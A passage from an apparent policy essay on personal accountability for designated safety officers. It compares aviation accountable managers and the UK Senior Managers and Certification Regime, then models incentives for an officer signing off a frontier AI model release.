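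The matter then goes to the safety review board, which the accountable manager chairs and whose members are the heads of the functional areas. According to the UK CAA's text, the board should ensure that "appropriate resources are allocated". The accountable manager can then pay for the pumps, ground some aircraft or restrict how they fly, or accept the risk. If the accountable manager pays, the safety manager checks that the work is done.

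The concern can stall at every stage. The engineer may keep quiet because she fears blame for having missed the wear earlier. The safety manager may rate the risk too low, especially if only a few engineers have reported it. A middle manager may accept the risk without telling anyone senior. ICAO and the American rule address this last problem by requiring companies to define which levels of management can accept a safety risk. But a company that sets the threshold for senior approval too high will leave its accountable manager unaware of many risks.

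The board's members run the departments that would lose money or aircraft if it took the pumps seriously. The safety manager is not listed as a member and only "may attend, as appropriate". A sensible accountable manager will always invite the safety manager, but one who prefers not to hear bad news can follow the guidance exactly and still have a board on which nobody's main job is safety.

The concern may also stall with someone above the accountable manager. In *Understanding the Role of an MRO's Accountable Manager*, Dundas discusses repair companies where the accountable manager reports to a managing director. He writes that the managing director may order cost savings but should not give instructions that compromise compliance, and that regulators expect the accountable manager to have the final word on safety. This is a reasonable description of what should happen, but the managing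 director presumably still decides on the accountable manager's pay and future, and the aviation rules above give the accountable manager no special protection against dismissal.

Mandatory reporting can help regulators see when a safety concern has stalled inside a company. Under Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, on reporting safety occurrences, an organisation that finds an actual or potential risk in a reported occurrence must send the regulator its preliminary analysis and any planned action within 30 days. It should normally send the final analysis within three months. In the United States, manufacturers that hold both the design and the production certificate for a product must give the regulator a summary of confidential employee reports every six months. These rules make it harder for a company to hide a report, though they don't force it to pay for a fix.

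### What the regulator can do about the manager

An airline applying for its certificate should give the regulator the accountable manager's name, position, qualifications and experience, and explain how the manager will ensure that all activities can be financed. EASA lists a new accountable manager as an example of a change that may affect the certificate or the management system, and such changes need approval in advance. If the manager leaves suddenly, the airline should tell the regulator as early as it can, and the regulator may set conditions on the airline's operations in the meantime.

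Having no accountable manager is one of the most serious breaches. The UK CAA's *145.B.350 Findings and corrective actions; observations* classes it as a level 1 finding for maintenance companies, so the regulator must immediately prohibit or limit the company's activities and, where appropriate, suspend or revoke its certificate. The UK CAA's *Airworthiness finding level and safety severity guidance* lets inspectors use some judgement, including about whether temporary measures are enough until a new manager arrives.

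A manager who is present but weak is a harder case. The regulator can record a lesser finding, for example that the manager lacks real control of the budget, require the company to correct it, and escalate if the company does not. Its last resort is to ground the airline, but that would strand passengers and endanger jobs, so a regulator may well hesitate to do it over doubts about one executive.

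A recent Indian case shows how regulators may divide the consequences between an airline and its managers. In November 2025 Air India flew an Airbus A320 eight times without a valid airworthiness review certificate. In its order, the regulator found the accountable manager "blameworthy", as The Financial Express reported, but it imposed the fine of about $110,000 on the airline. It also suspended two senior executives from the airline's airworthiness organisation, according to the trade publication ch-aviation.

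The following month IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled large numbers of flights after planning its crew rosters badly. According to Deccan Herald (2026), the regulator fined the airline 222 million rupees (about $2.45 million), cautioned the chief executive, and warned the accountable manager, who was the chief operating officer. It treated the senior vice president in charge of the operations control centre more severely, ordering the airline to relieve him of his operational duties and not to give him any accountable position.

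In both cases, people below the accountable manager appear to have suffered the heaviest personal consequences. They may have deserved it, since they were closer to the failures. But the cases are a reason to doubt that naming the person at the top is enough to concentrate punishment on that person.

### Personal liability comes from other laws

ORO.GEN.210 makes having a suitable accountable manager a condition of the company's certificate. It sets no fine, prison term or industry ban for a manager who does the job badly, and the EU leaves penalties to its member states. Any prison sentence would come from national law, usually from offences that apply to every industry, though people in aviation sometimes speak of the accountable manager as the one who goes to jail.

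In Britain, under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a director or manager is also guilty if the company commits a safety offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. They can face up to two years in prison. A manager whose gross negligence causes a death can also be charged with manslaughter. Neither offence depends on the title of accountable manager. Prosecutors would look at what the person did and what authority they really had, although the title and the signed commitment could help prove both.

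In France, involuntary manslaughter carries up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000, with higher penalties for deliberately breaching a specific safety duty. A person who caused the death only indirectly, as an executive usually would, is guilty only if the fault was deliberate or especially serious. The head of a business can also escape liability by proving that he or she took no part in the offence and had delegated the matter to someone with the necessary competence, authority and means. An airline's accountable manager can therefore remain accountable to the aviation regulator for a matter even when criminal liability for it has passed to a subordinate.

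Because of this separation, the regulator can demand a better manager or a larger budget without proving that anyone committed a crime, and a company has less reason to treat every inspection as the start of a prosecution. But an executive's personal risk depends heavily on the country and on whether anyone has died. Prosecutors have charged airline managers after some fatal accidents, while years of underfunding may have no consequences for the manager if they don't cause a crash.

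### Just culture and its limits

An accountable manager can act only on problems that staff are willing to report, and the people who know most about an error are often the ones who made it. Regulation 376/2014 therefore requires a "just culture", which protects front-line staff and others from punishment for actions, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training. Gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable.

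An employer may not penalise staff on the basis of an occurrence report, whether they wrote it or are only mentioned in it. The authorities may not use the report against those people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Member states may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned about only because someone reported it. Each organisation must adopt internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives. Employees can complain to a national body if their employer breaks the rules.

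None of these protections applies to wilful misconduct. They also do not apply when someone shows a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure of professional care, and this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The duty to refrain from proceedings is also subject to national criminal law, so an engineer could still be prosecuted. Because the protection covers the report itself, it offers little help if investigators learn of the mistake from wreckage or a witness.

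Reported information may be less protected outside the EU. Annex 19 requires governments to protect information from voluntary reporting systems but only recommends the same for mandatory ones. A government can lift the protection if the facts reasonably indicate that conduct amounting to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or "criminal activity" under national law may have caused the occurrence. Where ordinary carelessness that injures someone is a crime, this exception could cover many honest mistakes. ICAO also allows disclosure when someone judges, case by case, that the needs of justice outweigh the likely damage to future reporting. Pilots and engineers who fear prosecution may report less.

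Just culture covers managers as well as front-line staff, at least when a report mentions them. But it suits slips and misjudgements better than budget decisions. If the accountable manager reads the engineer's report about the pumps and refuses the money for no good reason, it will be hard to call the refusal inadvertent. The report that gives the engineer legal protection also puts the manager on notice, much as the FDA's letter about the Philadelphia warehouse did for John Park.

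### Whether the manager understands enough

An obvious objection is that the person accountable for safety may be the senior manager who knows least about it. A chief executive with a background in finance, for example, may be unable to tell a dangerous pump from a harmless one. CAMO.A.305 allows for this. It requires post-holders to show relevant knowledge, satisfactory experience and a "working knowledge" of the regulation, but the accountable manager needs only a "basic understanding".

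Part of the reply is that the manager is accountable for choosing competent people, paying for enough of them, making sure they have access, and acting on what they say, not for assessing the pump. A chief executive can do all of this without an engineering degree, and a regulator can check it by looking at vacancies, overdue maintenance and the minutes of the safety review board. If the best engineer were named instead, the accountable person would understand the danger but have no budget to remove it.

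However, the reply works less well when the experts disagree or when every option costs a lot. The head of flight operations can give an exact cost for grounding aircraft, while the safety manager may have only a risk rating of "medium" and a strong sense that the others are wrong. An accountable manager with a basic understanding of the rules may not know which questions to ask to settle the disagreement, and may give too much weight to the more precise number.

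The IndiGo case suggests that regulators expect more than the minimum anyway. According to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Disruptions in Dec*, the regulator warned the accountable manager for failing to assess how the winter schedule and new limits on crew duty hours would affect operations. That assessment requires understanding how many crews an airline needs. A chief operating officer ought to understand this, but a chief executive from outside the industry might have had to rely on the planners' judgment. The British guidance for manufacturers seems to have the better test, since it requires the manager to know enough to discuss major issues with the regulator and carry out improvements. A manager who could not do that would also struggle to notice when the specialists were wrong.

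## The UK Senior Managers Regime in finance

A large UK bank may have twenty or more senior managers, each answerable to a regulator for a different part of the business, whereas an airline has one accountable manager. They include the chief executive, as well as the heads of compliance and money-laundering reporting, who mostly check other people's decisions. Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers and behave in markets, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms.

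### What regulators could not prove after 2008

HBOS, one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders, nearly collapsed in 2008. By 2013, when the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported, the regulator had fined only one former HBOS executive.

The old Approved Persons Regime kept a register of approved individuals but did not make firms write down what each person was in charge of. After a failure, the regulator had to work out from minutes and organisation charts who had been responsible, and then prove that this person's own conduct had been unreasonable. The regulator could fail at the second step even when the first was easy. In 2012 a tribunal cancelled a £100,000 fine on the head of UBS's British wealth management business because the regulator had not proved that he responded unreasonably to weak controls he had largely inherited.

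Parliament replaced that system with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime through the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which rewrote parts of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA), the main statute on UK finance. The new regime began in March 2016 for banks and had spread to most regulated firms by 2021, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The certification part covers less senior staff who could still do serious harm in their jobs. Regulators do not approve these staff, but their firm must check every year that they are fit for the role and give them a certificate. Unlike a Qualified Person's certificate, which covers a product, this one covers the person.

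### How a bank divides up responsibility

Suppose a bank's chief operations officer is about to run the move of its small-business accounts to a new computer system. She needed a regulator's approval before she could take up her post. The bank first had to satisfy itself that she was "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and financially sound, and ask her previous employers for references. The regulator then made its own assessment. The law allows three months for this, but according to figures the FCA (2026) published in April, it decided 94.7% of recent applications within two months, and the PRA decided 98%. Regulators can also approve someone for a limited time or on conditions, but they seldom do, because the required formal notices can carry a stigma, as HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains.

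Her post is on a list of senior management functions in the regulators' rulebooks. Under FSMA, a role can go on the list if its holder manages part of the firm's regulated business that could have serious consequences for the firm or for wider UK interests. For banks, the list includes the chief executive, the finance director, the heads of risk, internal audit and compliance, and the chairs of the board and its main committees. Two further roles make it harder to keep the real decision-maker off the list. One covers anyone with overall responsibility for an area of the bank who holds no other listed role. The other covers people at a parent company who have significant influence over how the UK firm is run. The aviation rules have no equivalent role that would cover a managing director who restricts the accountable manager's budget.

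The rulebooks also list prescribed responsibilities, which are specific tasks that a firm must assign to a senior manager. They include the firm's defences against financial crime, its plan for recovering from a crisis and the protection of whistleblowers. The regulators expect one person to hold each responsibility. Two people may share one if they have a good reason, such as a job share, but then each answers for all of it. A bank must also ensure that every other area of its business has a senior manager with overall responsibility for it.

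Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which records the parts of the firm's affairs they manage. The firm sends it to the regulator with the application and revises it after any significant change. A separate management responsibilities map covers the whole bank and shows who is responsible for what, who reports to whom and how the board's committees fit in. In the example, the operations officer's statement covers technology, and the money-laundering reporting officer's covers oversight of the controls against laundering. If nobody is responsible for the data that passes from the accounts to the software that looks for suspicious payments, a regulator who reads the map carefully may notice.

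The last part is the conduct rules, which apply to nearly everyone in the firm except ancillary staff such as caterers and cleaners. They require people to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, and to be open with regulators. Four more rules apply to senior managers, who must keep their area under effective control and within the law as far as reasonable steps allow, delegate only to suitable people and supervise them properly, and disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to hear about. The disclosure rule gives a head of compliance a legal reason to speak to the regulator when the chief executive would prefer to wait. An ordinary Qualified Person has no similar general duty.

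### The duty of responsibility, element by element

After the move, the monitoring software receives no data from a tenth of the accounts. Nobody notices for nine months, and criminals launder money through those accounts.

FSMA gives the FCA three ways to sanction the operations officer. The FCA can show that she broke a conduct rule, that she was knowingly concerned in the bank's breach, or that she failed to meet the duty of responsibility in section 66A. The third way has four elements and requires neither dishonesty nor knowledge.

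| What the FCA must prove | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time | The register shows her approval and its dates |
| The firm broke a regulatory requirement at that time, or continued to break it | The bank lacked adequate controls against financial crime for nine months |
| The person was then responsible for managing any of the activities in which the breach occurred | Her statement covers technology, and she ran the move |
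| The person did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it continuing | She launched without testing the data feeds, or tested them badly |

The FCA has to prove all four elements on the civil standard, meaning that each is more likely than not to be true. The manager does not have to prove that her steps were reasonable. If she disputes the FCA's decision, she can refer it to the Upper Tribunal, which considers the evidence afresh. Section 66B gives the PRA a matching power over senior managers at the firms it supervises, with the same elements and burden of proof.

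Because of the second element, the duty of responsibility applies only if the firm has broken a requirement, however badly the manager behaved. An executive who loses a billion pounds on a foolish but lawful bet has not breached the duty, although she may have broken a conduct rule. A similar duty at a frontier developer would therefore have little effect until the law set requirements that the developer itself could break.

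Most disputes should be about the fourth element. Under its guidance, the FCA compares the manager's conduct with what a competent senior manager would have done at that time, in the same position and role, without the benefit of hindsight. It considers, among other things, what information the manager had or should have had, whether she reached a reasonable conclusion from it, how she chose and supervised the people she delegated to, and how long she had been in the job. A new manager who inherits a broken system gets time to find the fault, and firms must take reasonable steps to brief new senior managers on what they are taking over.

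The British test is close to the *Park* test in American food and drug law, which also depends on a person's authority, not their knowledge. But under *Park*, power mattered mainly when the defendant claimed he had none. In the British test, the words "in the senior manager's position" make power part of the definition of misconduct. A regulator that wants to punish someone with no budget therefore has to say what that person could reasonably have done without one.

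The FCA can fine a manager who fails the test, publish a statement of her misconduct, or suspend or restrict her approval. It can separately ban anyone who is not fit and proper from working in the industry. To set the fine for most breaches, it starts from a percentage of what the person earned in the job, up to 40% in the most serious cases, and then adjusts the figure. FCA rules forbid the firm from paying the fine or insuring her against it, so an indemnity can cover only her legal costs.

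### The reversed burden of proof

Parliament originally put the burden of proof for the fourth element on the manager. Under the 2013 Act, once the regulator had proved the first three, the manager was guilty of misconduct unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had recommended this. A manager knows what she did and why, while a regulator investigating years later has to piece it together from the bank's files. A manager who expects to have to justify her conduct also has a good reason to think about it beforehand and keep records.

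Critics replied that the state should prove wrongdoing before it ends someone's career, and some lawyers expected a challenge based on the right to a fair trial. Bankers warned that good candidates would refuse the jobs or spend their time building a paper trail. In October 2015, five months before the regime was due to start, the Treasury announced it would drop the reversed burden of proof. It was planning to extend the regime from banks to tens of thousands of other financial firms, many of them small, and considered the reversed burden disproportionate for them. It also argued that the duty to take reasonable steps would change behaviour, whoever had to prove the breach. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, thought the change made little difference to the regime's substance. The Labour opposition saw it as a concession to the banks. The present wording took effect on 10 May 2016, so no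 regulator ever used the reversed burden.

Bailey's view seems right for cases with good records, because the same emails will show whether a manager is at fault, whoever has to produce them. The rule decides cases where the records are poor. Suppose the operations officer says that she telephoned the software supplier before the launch and was assured that the feeds were working, but neither of them made a note. She would probably have lost under the 2013 version, while the FCA would probably lose under the present one. The 2013 version would also have given the regulator more leverage in settlement talks, where most cases end.

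Reversing the burden of proof might have been especially hard on people in control functions. The proof that a head of compliance warned her colleagues may be in the mailboxes of those who ignored her, and she usually loses access to her own mailbox if she leaves the bank. It is harder to say whether the reversal would have produced more cases. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, there had been no cases under the duty of responsibility by mid-2026. The burden of proof may partly explain this, but regulators can also use the conduct rules to reach much the same result.

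### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The Commission also wanted a criminal offence of reckless misconduct in the management of a bank. Parliament enacted a narrow version in section 36 of the 2013 Act, which covers senior managers at banks, building societies and the investment firms under the PRA, but not at insurers or credit unions. A prosecutor has to prove four things beyond reasonable doubt:

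- The manager took or agreed to a decision about how the institution would carry on its business, or failed to take steps that he or she could have taken to prevent it.
- The manager knew at the time that carrying out the decision might cause the institution to fail.
- The manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.
- Carrying out the decision did cause the failure.

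The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. A bank also counts as having failed if the authorities use their emergency powers to rescue it, for instance by selling it to a competitor overnight.

Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with this offence, and its wording makes it difficult to use. Banks rarely fail because of one decision. HBOS lent too much on commercial property over several years while relying on short-term borrowing. Thompson's problem of many hands would arise at a criminal trial, because an executive could point to dozens of other decisions and to the wider crisis. The offence also requires knowledge of the risk, which favours an executive who avoided asking about it. The duty of responsibility avoids this weakness because it covers what a competent manager would have found out.

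The first item on the list matters for control functions because a head of risk who attends the meeting, understands that the plan could make the bank fail and says nothing may have committed the crime without making any decision. The law requires only steps that the person could take, though, so it does not punish someone who objected through every available channel and was overruled.

### When the checker is a senior manager too

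The money-laundering reporting officer in the example is also a senior manager. The FCA makes him responsible for overseeing the bank's compliance with the regulator's rules on money-laundering controls, and requires the bank to give him enough authority, independence and resources. He usually also receives staff reports of suspicious activity under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 and decides whether to pass them to the National Crime Agency. If he has reasonable grounds for suspicion and fails to report, he can go to prison for up to five years.

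That second role gives him something close to a veto. Employees who suspect that a payment involves criminal property risk committing a laundering offence if they process it without his consent. He may consent only after he has told the agency and it has either agreed or not refused within seven working days. The chief executive cannot give consent in his place. But this power covers only particular payments, and he can only advise on the launch of a new computer system.

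Suppose the reporting officer asked for a two-week test of the data feeds, the operations officer refused to move the launch date, and the chief executive backed her. The FCA could investigate all three. The third element of the duty applies to anyone who managed "any" of the activities concerned, so one person's responsibility does not cancel another's. The outcome for each would depend on the fourth element, whether they took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. If the reporting officer put his warning in writing, took it to the board and told the FCA when the bank went ahead anyway, it would be hard to say what else he should have done. If he asked once and then failed to notice that the number of alerts had dropped by a tenth, he would deserve some of the blame, because reading those figures was his job. The operations officer would have to explain why the date mattered more than the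 test, and the chief executive why he agreed.

So naming the checker need not shift blame away from the people who run the business, but in practice it may. The bank's breach would be a failure of laundering controls, so the regulators would naturally start with the person who has "money laundering" in his title. The operations officer's statement of responsibilities may not mention laundering at all. The bank drafts these statements, and it can give the reporting officer broad responsibility for financial crime while leaving the money for it in someone else's budget. The regulators can look past the documents and reconstruct how the bank really worked, but the regime was supposed to make that kind of reconstruction unnecessary.

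The rules for banks contain some protection against this. A second senior manager, normally a non-executive director, is accountable for safeguarding the independence of the compliance function, and the same applies to risk and internal audit. If the chief executive halved the compliance budget after an awkward report, this director would have a personal reason to object. A bank also needs its board's approval to remove the head of risk. Neither the Qualified Person nor the airline safety manager has a colleague with a personal duty to protect their independence.

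The FCA also decided in 2019 that a bank's head of legal need not be a senior manager. Banks had asked whether the rule on overall responsibility required it. One worry was that a lawyer under investigation might need to reveal confidential legal advice to defend herself, although the confidentiality belongs to the bank. Another was that personal exposure to the regulator might make a lawyer's advice less independent. A safety adviser could raise the second objection too, though lawmakers evidently did not find it persuasive for compliance or risk roles.

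### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Firms have complained for years that the regime involves too much paperwork. The government began a review in December 2022, and in July 2025 the government and the two regulators published proposals aimed at halving the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. The work has two phases because the regulators could change their own rules immediately, but changing FSMA required Parliament.

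The regulators published their final rules for the first phase on 22 April 2026. Most took effect on 24 April, others on 10 July, and changes on non-financial misconduct, such as bullying, on 1 September, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). HSF Kramer and the FCA describe the main changes.

| Subject | Before | Since 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover for an absent senior manager | A stand-in could serve for 12 weeks, by which time the regulator had to have approved a successor | The firm has 12 weeks to submit the application |
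| Statements of responsibilities and maps | An update after each significant change | Up to six months to report changes |
| Criminal record checks | Valid for three months | Valid for six months, and unnecessary for moves within a group |
| References from former employers | Six weeks to reply | Four weeks to reply |
| Certification | Separate certificates for overlapping roles | One is enough, which cuts the number of certified roles by about 15% |
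| Larger firms with extra duties | Financial thresholds from 2019 | Many thresholds rise by 30% |

None of this alters the duty of responsibility, but the six-month window could make it harder to enforce. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the PRA has clarified that firms need to submit only the latest version of each document. If a bank moves a responsibility from one person to another and back within six months, the regulator may never receive the version in between, and would have to rely on the bank's records to show who was responsible when something went wrong. However, the FCA has closed a small gap by making clear that a stand-in is subject to the senior manager conduct rules while waiting for approval.

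The PRA also revised its guidance on the role for people at parent companies. Some respondents to the consultation thought the change was bigger than the PRA intended, so it reworded its examples in the final version. HSF Kramer still reads the guidance as extending the role to "controllers", the owners of a firm, and calls this a potential misstep because a separate set of rules already covers ownership. The FCA did not follow the PRA's change. The disagreement is about how far up a corporate group personal accountability should go, which matters wherever an owner can overrule the managers.

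HM Treasury published its plans for the second phase on the same day in April, after receiving 58 responses to its consultation. The Treasury would remove the Certification Regime from FSMA and let the regulators write a lighter replacement. For some senior roles, a firm would assess the candidate itself and notify the regulator of the appointment, without waiting for approval. The Treasury would also remove from FSMA the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities and the duties to train staff in the conduct rules and report breaches of them. The regulators could replace these with requirements in their own rulebooks.

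Most respondents supported these plans. A minority warned that firms might appoint unsuitable people under pressure, for instance from a group's headquarters abroad, and that regulators would lose an objective check. Some said cutting too many senior roles would leave gaps or give the remaining people too much responsibility. Others said the statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities help stop inconsistent governance inside firms from diluting those responsibilities. The Treasury concluded that the regulators could already shorten the list of roles without new legislation. It answered the other objections mostly by saying that the regulators would keep their powers to make rules and to intervene after an appointment.

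On 22 October 2026 the regulators began consulting on how they would use the new freedom. They propose to end formal certification for about 139,000 people. *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* (Norman, 2026) reports that notification would replace approval for non-executive senior roles, while core executives would still need approval. If the change covers the directors who safeguard the independence of compliance and risk, the regulators would no longer vet them before they start. According to EconoTimes, notified managers would still be subject to the duty of responsibility and the senior manager conduct rules.

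The FCA estimates that the proposals would cut firms' annual compliance costs by £229.9 million, or about 53%, which implies that the regime now costs them roughly £430 million a year. It puts the net benefit over ten years at £1.91 billion, but accepts that the regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Some lawyers warn in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that notification could create openings for "bad apples". Regulators can still ban or fine people for misconduct, but a regulator that stops checking candidates depends more on these sanctions, which have been rare.

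The second phase depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. The Lords passed it, and it reached the Commons on 15 September. As of 27 November it was still there, apparently at committee stage, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). In July, the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote in *SMCR+ View* (2026) that people expected the bill to become law by the end of the year. The consultation on the new rules closes on 22 January 2027. The FCA plans to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them into force in the second half, if Parliament passes the bill in time.

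## When a personal duty strengthens an officer and when it does not

Lawmakers regulating medicine, aviation and finance hoped that people with something to lose would be harder to pressure. Research on bargaining and liability explains why this can happen and how a company can prevent it.

### The advantage of being unable to give way

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him,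 so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he saw this continually while negotiating over foreign aid for the Marshall Plan.

A personal duty can make a safety officer's refusal more credible, as a bet against paying above a set price does for the buyer in Schelling's example. If signing carries no personal risk, a chief executive who wants an early release will expect the officer to give in if pressed long enough. If signing could end the officer's career, the officer can point to the law, and a refusal looks less like stubbornness or disloyalty. Schelling also counts the "right" to be sued among companies' legal privileges, because nobody would lend to a company that could not bind itself to repay. Similarly, a regulator has more reason to trust a signature if a false one would hurt the person who gave it.

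The tactic works only if the other side can see the commitment and cannot cancel it. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. A regulator is unlikely to release an officer, but the company can get much the same result by promising to reimburse the officer for any fine.

The other side can also argue that the commitment does not apply. An executive might tell the officer that the law requires only reasonable steps, and that the team has already taken them. Schelling therefore advises anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgment about when to carry it out. A Qualified Person can point to a written specification. An AI safety officer could do something similar if the company had agreed, before testing began, on the result that would stop a release. A duty only to be "satisfied" that the model is safe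 leaves more room for argument.

The chief executive may also have made a commitment, for instance by announcing a launch date to investors. Schelling warns that two people who commit themselves to incompatible positions can reach a stalemate. The officer has some advantage because the duty comes with the job and so predates every launch date, but only if the executive remembers the duty before announcing the date.

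The seller in Schelling's example also needs this particular buyer. If someone else were offering $19,000, the first buyer would lose the house because of the bet. Similarly, an officer's inability to give way is useful only if the company needs the officer's signature.

### Gatekeepers and the ways round them

Legal scholars call someone in this position a gatekeeper, a term that comes from the law professor Reinier Kraakman. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) is about people who are not the main wrongdoers but can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to approve false accounts. The law can make such people liable if they cooperate when they should have refused.

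According to Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), a later survey of the field, how well this works depends largely on how easily a wrongdoer can bypass an honest gatekeeper. It also depends on whether the gatekeeper has the expertise to recognise a dangerous release and enough assets at stake to try to stop it.

A frontier developer could get around its safety officer in several ways. If only company policy required the officer's signature, the chief executive could change the policy. If the law required it, the company could still replace the officer or appoint someone compliant from the start. It might also call a release a limited preview that needs no signature, or use the model only inside the company. A law that gave the officer a veto would have to define what counts as a release and who may sign after a refusal.

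### How much one person can lose

A gatekeeper's assets matter because nobody can pay more than they have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. People in this position may take too little care or engage in too much risky activity. An accident involving an advanced AI model could cost billions, so no fine on an officer would come close to the harm. Shavell notes that the threat of prison may influence people whose assets are too small to cover the harm, but that prison is costly for society.

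A smaller personal penalty can still be useful, because the threat of dismissal may not be enough to make an employee careful. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example in which carelessness raises the chance of a $500,000 accident from 1% to 4%, and being careful costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000. If the worst the firm can do after an accident is withhold a wage of about $32,000, carelessness costs him only about $970 on average, so he does not take care. If the state can also fine him $100,000, carelessness costs him about $4,000 on average, so he takes care.

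The firm benefits as well. Its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000, even though it has to raise wages to make up for the extra effort and the risk of a fine. The firm in this example pays for all the harm, so it wants its employees to be careful, and a company in the same position should welcome a personal duty on its safety officer. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe, or that fears losing a race to a competitor, may prefer an officer who signs off without objecting.

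### A simple model of the decision to sign

The following model is illustrative and its numbers are invented. The officer has to decide whether to sign for a release and considers only his or her own average losses. Six quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the release causes serious harm.
- *S* is what the officer loses if a regulator or court imposes a sanction, including future earnings.
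- *f* is the chance of a sanction if the officer signs and serious harm follows.
- *q* is the chance that the company overrides a refusal and releases the model anyway.
- *g* is the chance of a sanction if the officer refuses on the record, the company overrides the refusal and serious harm follows.
- *C* is what refusing costs the officer, such as a lost bonus or a greater risk of dismissal.

Signing costs the officer *p* × *f* × *S* on average. Refusing costs *C*, plus *p* × *q* × *g* × *S*, because the release can cause harm after a refusal only if the company goes ahead. The officer therefore refuses when:

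*p* × *S* × (*f* − *q* × *g*) > *C*

Suppose the chance of harm is 2%, the officer could lose £5 million, the chance of a sanction after signing is 50%, and refusing costs £30,000.

| Situation | *q* | *g* | Left side | Officer's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company cannot override a refusal | 0 | Irrelevant | £50,000 | Refuses |
| The company is certain to override, and a recorded refusal gives no protection | 1 | 0.5 | £0 | Signs |
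| The company is certain to override, but a recorded refusal gives good protection | 1 | 0.1 | £40,000 | Refuses |
| The company cannot override, but insurance covers 80% of the officer's loss | 0 | Irrelevant | £10,000 | Signs |

In the second case, the officer is a potential scapegoat who faces the same risk of punishment whether or not they sign. If lawmakers reacted to a disaster by raising the penalty to £50 million, the job would become more frightening, but the officer would have no more reason to refuse, because the left side would still be zero. Even an uncertain override can lead the officer to sign. With *g* at 0.5, the officer signs once the chance of an override exceeds 40%.

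In the third case, the officer refuses, but the company still releases the model and the chance of harm is still 2%. The refusal does nothing to protect the public, though it protects the officer because a later investigator can see from the record who knew about the danger and who chose to go ahead.

A written record of the officer's refusal can protect the public indirectly if it deters the person who decides whether to override the officer. Suppose the chief executive also stands to lose £5 million, and a written refusal raises the chance of a sanction after serious harm from 20% to 50%. The chief executive's average loss from going ahead then rises from £20,000 to £50,000. If launching on time were worth £40,000 to the chief executive, the record would be enough to prevent the override. But the rewards from a major launch could be far larger, in which case the record would not be enough.

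Insurance reverses the officer's choice in the fourth case by reducing the possible loss from £5 million to £1 million. An officer with a veto refuses whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1.2% without insurance, but only when it exceeds 6% with insurance.

These thresholds are too precise to use in practice, since nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of an AI disaster from a 3% chance. The model also leaves out conscience, professional pride and the fear of ruin, any of which could make someone more cautious than these averages imply. It also treats refusal as final, but many officers may refuse to sign only until the company has run another test or fixed a safeguard, and the company may agree because that is cheaper than a long delay. The officer's bargaining power may do the most good here, since it makes the release safer without preventing it.

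### Refusing too often

The officer in the model gains nothing if the release goes well. Suppose the release would bring users and the company benefits worth £50 million, while serious harm would cost £1 billion. At a 2% chance of harm, the average harm is £20 million, so the release is worthwhile. An officer with a veto would still refuse, because signing would cost the officer £50,000 on average and refusing only £30,000.

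The same officer can also be too permissive. If serious harm would cost £10 billion, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of £100 million, twice the benefit of the release. The officer would still sign, because 1% is below the 1.2% threshold. In both examples, the officer can lose at most £5 million, however large the disaster.

Job security lowers an officer's cost of refusing, which is usually its purpose. If it cut that cost from £30,000 to £5,000, an officer with a veto would refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeded 0.2%. An officer who faces a heavy penalty and has both a veto and a secure job might therefore block almost everything. Kraakman's survey reports a similar argument by the law professor Bruce Chapman, that placing liability on the company in practice stops managers from complying excessively to protect themselves.

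One remedy is to punish only carelessness. Shavell explains that a negligence rule gives people with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because proper care removes the risk of a penalty instead of only reducing it. Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend a negligence rule for employees and strict liability for the firm. In the model, suppose a thorough assessment reduces the chance of a sanction after signing from 0.5 to 0.05. The left side then falls to £5,000, and an officer who has done the work can sign for a release with a 2% chance of harm.

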